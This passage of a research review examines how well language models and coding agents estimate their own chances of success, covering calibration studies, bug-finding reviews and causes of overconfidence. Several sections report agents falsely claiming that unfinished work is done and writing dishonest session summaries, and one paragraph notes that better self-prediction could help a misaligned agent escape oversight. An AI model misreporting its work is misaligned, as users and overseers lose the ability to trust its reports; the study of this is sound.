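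For all three models, AUROC was higher before the work than after it, although a reviewer of the finished patch has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch makes the reviewer focus on whether it looks plausible and less on what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The copy that read only the code estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. The copy that read the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

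The evidence for this pattern is weak. GPT's AUROC after the work was 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which largely overlaps the interval of 0.50 to 0.75 for its estimates before the work. Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four intervals include 0.5, so either model could have been guessing at either stage. The fact that all three models fit the pattern is only mildly suggestive, because this would happen by chance one time in eight even if their results were independent, and the models shared the same 100 tasks.

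Barkan and colleagues had more data and did not find this pattern. They ran ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software repairs. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or a script. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call. Several Claude Sonnet models also did markedly better when reflecting on the submitted answer than in their last estimates during the work.

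Reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, judged themselves about as well as the other models or worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better. The four they included were o1, GPT-5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, the last three with reasoning switched on.

### Which way confidence moves

The two studies differ on how Claude's confidence changes during a task. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters.

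| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | The agent doing the work | A separate copy reading the record |
| What the prompt stresses | Accurate estimates, given the tool calls left | Whether the approach is sound, and signs of confusion |
| When | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, with larger changes |
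| Claude models | Sonnet models, including 3.7 and 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |

Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which one reversed the trend. The prompt and the choice of judge seem the most likely causes. A separate copy of the model that reads a half-finished attempt and is asked about signs of confusion will find failed commands and no working patch. Opus 4.5's average estimate rose from 17% to 61% when a copy saw the finished patch without the steps that led to it, which suggests the 17% was largely a reaction to unfinished work.

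The studies agree more on discrimination. Sonnet's AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value, because its confidence rose quickly on tasks it would solve and then slowly caught up on tasks it would fail. Opus 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, as its confidence dropped more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A falling estimate from Claude was therefore a poor reason to stop an attempt early. Gemini's AUROC rose during the work, as did that of most OpenAI models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, but GPT-5.2-Codex stayed near chance.

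Step-by-step figures need careful interpretation. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score pooled over all steps reflects how hard the task is and how far the agent has got, as well as real foresight.

### Looking for bugs

In their standard review prompt, Kaddour and colleagues show a copy of the model the patch and ask how likely it is to be correct. In their bug-finding prompt, they tell the copy to find problems. It explores the surrounding code, then searches for flaws such as edge cases and gaps, and reports its findings before giving a probability.

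One task was to add a new identifier to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The standard reviewer noted that the program treats other identifiers the same way and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and saw that the function assembling the output would still omit the identifier. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

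Prompting models to look for bugs gave the best calibration of any review method for finished patches. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. The prompt did not always work, as the 85% in the login example showed.

When most patches fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration without making the reviewer better at identifying the failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell for successful and failed patches.

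| Model | Fall on successes (points) | Fall on failures (points) | AUROC, standard | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT improved by lowering its estimates uniformly. A correction fitted to its standard estimates calibrated them far better (ECE 0.01), though a correction can achieve that by moving every estimate close to the average success rate. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones, as we would expect if they had found real bugs. With so few tasks, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

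Combining the estimates made before and after the work shows the same trade-off between calibration and ranking. Using the lower estimate gave better calibration than the standard review. Using the higher one gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65, but also their worst overconfidence.

A second opinion from another company's model would have done little to help catch wrong predictions. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, all three agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

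Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models overrate patches because they favour their own writing. They had GPT and Gemini each judge both models' patches on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Gemini rated its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues read GPT's result as self-preference and Gemini's as the opposite, and conclude that self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence. But both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT's patches also succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so a simpler explanation may be that both judges were responding to quality.

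### Judging finished work later in 2026

Some models released since then rate themselves too low. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. The true score was the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their self-scores were only weakly related to their true scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

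Opus 5 may not be much better than Opus 4.8 at judging its own work. Opus 4.8 often gave itself about 80 and passed 65% of the tests on average. Opus 5 passed about 97% on average, and gave itself 86 on two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7%. As with the trivia predictions, a self-score that hardly changes can go from too high to too low just because the work improves. When both newer models did badly on the source code of PHP, a large programming language, each guessed around 70, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The comparison between generations is also imprecise, because the older models were asked to score themselves at the end of the task instructions, while the newer ones were asked separately after the task.

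Other work from 2026 still found that agents were overconfident on average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found this on long, specialised tasks, where giving the agent more information improved calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it with three ways of asking agents how confident they were, although the estimates were useful for ranking.

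Suvarna and colleagues tested more cleanly whether models can tell successful attempts from failed ones after the work is done. They had each model score 32 attempts at the same task and pick the best, so recognising which tasks are hard didn't help. When the attempts came from Qwen3.5-9B on the easier tasks, a random pick succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect judge would have succeeded 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks succeeded 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2's picks from the same attempts succeeded 65% of the time. When GLM-5.2 judged its own attempts, it closed 74% of the gap between random and perfect choice on the easier tasks and 52% on the harder ones. Models can therefore recognise some of their own failures when they are given a full log and told not to trust claims of success.

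Small models can be very lenient judges. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated beforehand that it had an 18% chance of success. It succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but afterwards scored 31 of them as successes. *SWE-Critix* (2026) found a similar bias in an untrained Qwen3 model, which accepted nearly every failed attempt in a test set of more than 43,000 coding runs.

### Reporting unfinished work as done

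Users usually read an agent's closing report rather than ask it for a probability of success, and many decide from that report whether to check the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions recorded up to April 2026 and found 16,118 breakdowns in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

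Breakdowns became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving false reports grew. This growth is not statistically significant within code-editor sessions alone or command-line sessions alone. A shift towards command-line agents, where false reports make up a larger share of breakdowns, may explain part of the growth.

Counting complaints misses the false reports that nobody noticed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions against the record of what the agent had done (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims, so a false claim often appeared alongside true ones.

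Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every command began with a comment and the new code discarded commands that did. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung at once. Both agents had done real work but drew too strong a conclusion from it, which is a form of overconfidence even without a stated probability. Sorting out such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user.

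Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent told the customer that the job was done. This rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 at 30–35%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

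How often agents falsely claimed success depended as much on the setting as on the model. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. An outside check may discourage false claims, though Advani studied only one setting with such a check and found only 15 false claims in it.

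Evidence from later in 2026 is more favourable. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small repositories where a shortcut would look like a finished job. Most never reported a shortcut as a finished job in 12 runs, and the worst two did so twice. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026), models wrote summaries of coding sessions that had failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest 65.2% of the time, Fable 5's 4.6% and Opus 4.8's 3.7%. Anthropic also says its later model Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

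The problem persists. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, Opus 5.5 repaired more of a fraud-labelling system than Sonnet 5.5 did. It still failed the task because its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when known problems remained.

A model that reports its results honestly can still misjudge its work. Opus 4.8 rarely wrote a dishonest summary when the session showed failing tests, but it overrated its work by about 20 points in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiment, where hidden tests decided the score.

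## Why do models misjudge themselves?

Researchers have offered four main explanations: grading rewards guessing, training favours confident wording, models learn what to say about themselves from text about earlier models, and some of the information inside a model never appears in its output. More than one can be true, because they concern different steps in building and using a model.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning), in which the model imitates example replies. Reinforcement learning or a related method then makes highly scored outputs more likely. In preference training, the scores come from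 people's choices between replies.

### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess never scores worse than a blank, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. A model optimised for such scores will learn to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

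A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a model loses t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can use it to decide when to answer "I don't know".

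Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate*, illustrates the effect of this grading with two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns give the score per hundred questions, first with no penalty for wrong answers and then with a penalty of one point each (t = 0.5).

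| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The comparison shows that this grading rewards guessing, but not that it caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

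The arithmetic explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then says it is 95% sure. A student who guesses at every question can still know which answers were guesses, and right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence. The arithmetic also doesn't explain the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found before models had attempted a task, when they had nothing to guess at.

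A model can also make errors without being overconfident. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a well-calibrated base model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, but it will give those wrong answers suitably low probabilities.

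### Training that favours confident wording

Pretraining rewards calibration in base models, because it penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favoured answers on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its penalty by moving some probability to other answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They argue, with partial proofs, that pretraining makes these easy improvements if the model can tell in advance which answers it is likely to give.

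Researchers measured calibration by sampling fifty answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Reinforcement learning lacks pretraining's safeguard against miscalibration. If one answer has the highest expected reward, a model maximizes its reward by always giving that answer. Its measured confidence would then be 100%, even if the answer is right only 60% of the time.

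The best-known example of post-training making a model's calibration worse comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI plotted the probability GPT-4 gave to each option in a multiple-choice exam against how often that option was right. The model was close to perfectly calibrated before post-training and markedly less so afterwards. The plots cover one model and part of one exam, and they don't show which step of post-training caused the change.

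Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, identified one likely cause, the reward model. This is a second model that learns from pairs of replies which one people prefer, and then scores the assistant's outputs during reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, its training minimises

Loss = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

where R is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. Nothing in it checks whether a reply's confidence matches its accuracy.

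Leng and colleagues made two copies of each reply and added a random confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating higher, even when people had rejected the reply. Preference data rarely contain such ratings, so the reward models had probably learned to score confident wording higher in general. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only on good replies. Assistants trained with it were better calibrated than those trained with the original, which is evidence that the bias causes overconfidence.

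Newer tests confirm that post-training harms calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as the base models did. Confident right answers also became more common, but by their counts the error rate among confident answers still rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained ones.

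Some of this overconfidence comes from the chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions. On average, post-training raised expected calibration error by 13.1 percentage points, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7. Huang and colleagues also conclude that post-training's changes to the weights matter more than the format, but their counts support this less clearly. Without the format, three post-trained models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as their base models. But removing the format eliminated about half of the extra confident errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B.

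The format matters partly because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own message and once as the user's. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, though the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. This can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence in coding, because the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were separate copies that hadn't written the patches. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that preference training can lead models to shift their confidence towards the user's beliefs.

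Researchers disagree about which part of post-training worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning did, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did little further harm. But Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the one that also had preference training did not. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model had an expected calibration error of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning.

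Differences in training data may explain some of the conflict. The 2023 study found that poorly distributed synthetic examples did more harm, whereas the 2026 study used the model's own correct reasoning for some of its tasks. Reinforcement learning isn't always harmful either. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared training methods for reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence for choosing among finished answers, while supervised fine-tuning gave better signals for deciding when to stop reasoning early.

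A preference for confident wording could explain why most models up to early 2026 were overconfident, but not why some later models rate themselves too low.

### A self-image taken from older text

Most pretraining text predates the model, so it can't record what the model can do. It does describe earlier language models, including their test scores and well-known blunders. When someone asks a model how well it would do at a task, the model may answer from those descriptions.

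Models borrow parts of their self-description from human writing. According to *The Artificial Self*, they sometimes claim to have taken physical actions or learned things from personal experience, even though they have no bodies. The article predicts that these inconsistencies will fade as models train on more text by and about AI.

The evidence that models also take their estimates of their own ability from older text is indirect. In Variengien's tests, recent models underestimated their general ability, and a strong and a weak model gave similar estimates, as they might if both relied on the same text. But models that give much the same number for every question would produce the same pattern. That habit would not explain why several models tended to delegate numerical questions that they were good at in Ackerman's Delegate Game. Older language models were known for being bad with numbers,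 so a model that relied on their reputation might behave this way.

Researchers could test directly whether text about a model shapes how it judges its own ability. They could take copies of one model and continue training some on documents that describe it as strong in chemistry, for example, and others on documents that describe it as weak. If the copies then predicted different chemistry scores for themselves but earned the same scores, the documents would have changed how they judged their ability.

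An easier test would compare models whose training text ends at different dates. If the explanation is right, a model's estimates of its own abilities should match the abilities of the models described in its training text more closely than they match its actual abilities. It should also underestimate itself most in the fields where models have advanced fastest since that text was collected.

This explanation could account for underestimation, because a new model is usually better than the models described in its training text. But by the same reasoning, the models of 2023 to 2025 should also have underestimated themselves, and most overestimated themselves. Perhaps their training text included little about language models, so they relied on human writing or on descriptions of fictional computers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a related suggestion, that models imitate the way people express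 certainty. Until someone measures how the training text describes each ability, the explanation can fit an error in either direction, which makes it hard to refute.

Pretraining text also cannot explain the change in token probabilities that Huang and colleagues measured. The post-trained model made many more confident errors than its base model, even though both share the same pretraining text.

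### Information that does not reach the words

A model may have useful information about its chance of success and still state a poor estimate. For example, Mammen and colleagues' probe separated successful from failed database queries much better than token probabilities did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared three measures of confidence in the same models. The first was the probability the model gave to each lettered option. For the other two, they asked the model whether each of the four options was right, one at a time, and recorded either P(True) or the percentage it stated. The table gives ECE for the larger model in each family.

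| Model | Version | Option probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | Base | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Base | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Since only one option in four is right, a model that stated 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75. The percentages stated by the post-trained Qwen and Gemma models had an ECE close to that, although their token probabilities had a much lower one. The gap already existed in the base models, so post-training can't be its only cause. However, base models haven't been trained to answer requests for a percentage, which may explain some of their poor replies.

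The way people ask models to rate themselves also loses information. Liu and colleagues review a study by Dai of models including GPT-5.2, in which more than three-quarters of the replies on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 gave consistently more informative answers. Changing the scale can't give a model new knowledge, so its replies on the wider scale must have left out some of what it knew.

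However, Tian and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found in 2023 that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. A probe's success can also be misleading. Because the probe is trained on labelled outcomes, it may pick up which kinds of task a model tends to fail, even if nothing in the model links those kinds of task to failure.

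Some errors may produce no internal sign that a model could report. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers to see which token each layer would predict. In Mistral-7B, the eventual answer's lead over the alternatives stayed near zero for most of the layers and grew sharply in roughly the last 15%. Confident wrong answers developed in much the same way as confident right ones. The logit lens detects only what the output step can turn into tokens, so a trained probe might still find a difference.

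Repeated sampling did little better. Huang and colleagues measured how much each model's sampled answers varied in meaning. In the base models, this variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, but in the post-trained models the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. Post-training may therefore destroy some of this information as well as hide it. It doesn't always do so, since Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of their assistant models by flattening their probabilities.

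Research on introspection asks whether a model can report its internal states at all. Liu and colleagues define introspection as access to knowledge that comes from internal states and that an outside observer can't get, which rules out predicting failure because a question looks difficult. The experiments they review give mixed results:

- Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes detected the concept, but the ability was fragile.
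- Li and colleagues showed models examples labelled with readings of their own activations. The models could learn to report or control some patterns, but only within a small part of their activation space.
- Song and colleagues tested models' introspection about their knowledge of language and reached a negative conclusion.
- Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't tell how long its own reasoning was. In another study, smaller models trained on R1's outputs did track internally how far through their reasoning they were.

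The result from Li and colleagues suggests how a signal could influence a model's behaviour without affecting what the model says about itself, if the signal lay outside what the model can report. Models may also be getting better at reporting. Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, whereas GPT-4o was not.

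Even a signal that a model can use may change with the setting. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, models changed their earlier answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so the confidence measured in the earlier test may not be what guided their later choice to answer or delegate. Habits from post-training may also make some models reluctant to delegate, as OpenAI's models were in almost every test.

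### Errors in both directions

Grading that rewards guessing and training that favours confident wording both push models towards overconfidence. Neither explains why Claude Opus 5 usually underrated the programs it rebuilt, or why Sonnet 3.5 expected to do worse on trivia than it did. Training that rewards caution too strongly could cause underconfidence instead.

Step-by-step reasoning can also produce underconfidence. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through mathematics problems, the most common answer was often right, but only a small majority of samples gave it. Confidence here is the share of samples that agree, so if 30 of 50 give the right answer, the confidence is only 60%. The researchers' theory allows for this, because a model that must work through a problem can't tell beforehand which answer it will reach. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were underconfident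 on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set of problems. These figures measure how consistent a model's answers are, so they don't explain why a model states a low percentage.

When a model states an estimate of its own performance, it may be relying on a picture of itself from older text, or its words may be only weakly linked to its internal signals. Either could explain both overestimates and underestimates. In both cases, the estimate may hardly change when the model's performance does, as the self-scores of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggest.

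Whether a model overestimates or underestimates itself also depends on how much confidence it needs before it acts. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on experiments like Ackerman's, found that some models lean towards overconfidence in their choices and others towards underconfidence. Two models with equally good internal signals could therefore err in opposite directions.

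## Do models revise their view of themselves after seeing their results?

Some overconfident models become more cautious after failures. But they get only slightly better, if at all, at predicting which tasks they will fail, and many misjudge their record even when they can read it.

### Contracts with visible results

In their contracts experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor whose goal was to maximise profit. For each of the nine short Python tasks, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for succeeding or lost a dollar for failing. If it declined, it earned nothing and never learned whether it would have succeeded. The researchers also told the models that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful.

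To set the chance of success at 50%, the researchers collected 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, and each model went through one trial of each sequence. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers swapped out the tasks that didn't fit those two models.)

A model that accepts every contract earns 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0 on average. A model with perfect foresight accepts only the solvable half, so it earns 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over nine. For a model that accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones,

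Expected profit per contract = (a − b) / 2

Declining more contracts at random therefore doesn't raise earnings, because a and b fall together. Greater caution raises earnings only if the model can already tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones to some extent. Suppose a model accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, and so earns 4 cents per contract. If it ranks the tasks as before but requires more confidence before accepting, it might accept 65% and 35%. It would then earn 15 cents per contract, with no change in its AUROC.

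Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in this way. Over the nine contracts, its AUROC did not rise and its average stated confidence fell only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the same sequences. Its AUROC improved slightly, but its acceptance rate and stated confidence stayed almost the same and its profit stayed near zero.

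The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, again mainly by accepting fewer contracts. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, but Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC fell for several smaller models. Every model's average stated confidence stayed above 50%, although each could complete only half of the contracts.

Every model solved the same tasks and failed the rest, so the AUROC figures may mostly reflect how hard the tasks would look to anyone.

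### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated estimates. They tested two conditions for rationality: a model should accept a contract whenever its confidence is above some threshold, which may depend on its profit so far, and its decisions should maximise the expected value of a utility function that rises with profit. For each level of profit, they looked for the threshold that best matched a model's decisions. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

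A model that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success. A higher threshold means that the model is averse to risk. At the threshold p, a model with profit w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far accepts a contract only if it is at least 80% confident of success. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0 at that threshold, so u(−1) = −4, which means a lost dollar counts four times as much as a gained one. All the models were risk-averse at every level of profit. This helps to explain why a small fall in Sonnet 3.5's confidence led to a large fall in the number of contracts it accepted, because many of its estimates were presumably just above its threshold.

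The claim of rationality is weaker than it sounds. The equation can be rearranged as

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If one step in utility is positive, the next must be too. Any thresholds between 0 and 1 therefore produce a rising utility function, and only the first condition can fail. A model that accepts every contract automatically meets that condition. The models also wrote their percentage before their decision in the same reply, so the percentage was already in the text when they decided. The experiment does show that the models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence.

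This seems to conflict with MetaLoop, in which Petrova and colleagues found only one model that combined good calibration with rational wagers. The results differ partly because Barkan and colleagues judged each decision against the model's own estimate and allowed for any degree of caution, so a badly calibrated model could still count as rational.

Differences in prompting may also explain some of the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence just before each decision and, like Kumaran and colleagues, urged them to decline when unsure. But a wager is also an explicit choice, so prompting probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

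Better self-knowledge could also make models more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where one failed step can lead to detection. An agent that can predict its failures is more useful to the attacker. This ability would also help a misaligned agent trying to acquire resources or escape oversight. The researchers think overconfidence currently limits these risks, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly. Some of the models they tested already made better decisions after seeing a few results.

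### Estimating ability from users' reactions

The contracts experiment gave a correct verdict on every attempt, but users often accept wrong answers or don't comment at all. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can work out their strengths from this kind of feedback. Each of 18 models went through 50 sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions, covering 20 exam subjects such as anatomy and formal logic. A language model played the user and reacted to each answer. Each simulated user was an expert in three subjects, where it was told to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In the other subjects, it was told to accept right answers and either accept wrong ones or express uncertainty.

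After each session, the model read a shortened record of the questions and reactions, labelled by subject, and estimated its accuracy in each subject. It had answered each question without seeing the earlier ones, so the experiment tests whether a model can judge itself from a record, not whether its confidence changes as it works.

Yin and colleagues score the estimates by Capability Boundary Fidelity (CBF). If D is the set of subjects, p̂(d) the model's estimated accuracy in subject d and p*(d) its actual accuracy on the session's questions,

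CBF = 1 − (1/|D|) Σ |p̂(d) − p*(d)|

Suppose a model answers 90% of anatomy questions and 50% of logic questions correctly, but estimates its scores at 80% and 70%. Its errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15, so its CBF is 0.85. If it had estimated 70% for both subjects, its CBF would be almost as high, at 0.80, even though its estimates would show no difference between the subjects.

When the researchers gave the models their actual accuracy in each subject and asked them to report it, all 18 scored 1.000. The table shows how six of them scored without those figures, first when guessing with no record of the session and then when reading the record. The last column gives the score for answering 50% for every subject.

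| Model | Questions right | CBF, guess with no record | CBF, estimate from record | CBF, always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.570 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.582 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 0.719 | 0.821 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 0.316 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7% | 0.734 | 0.549 | 0.736 |

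For 15 of the 18 models, the estimate made from the record was worse than the guess made without it. For six, it was worse than answering 50% every time.

The comparison should have favoured the record, because it described the same questions on which the researchers scored the model. Fifty questions spread over 20 subjects leave two or three per subject, so a model's accuracy in one session can be far from its long-run accuracy. If a model's long-run accuracy in a subject is 80% and it answers two questions, it will get both right 64% of the time, one right 32% of the time and neither right 4% of the time. An estimate of 80% would be off by 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.256 on average, so even if this model knew its long-run accuracy exactly, its CBF would be only about 0.74.

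However, a model doesn't need much self-knowledge to score well on its guesses. One that gets 96% of the questions right can score well by guessing a high number for every subject.

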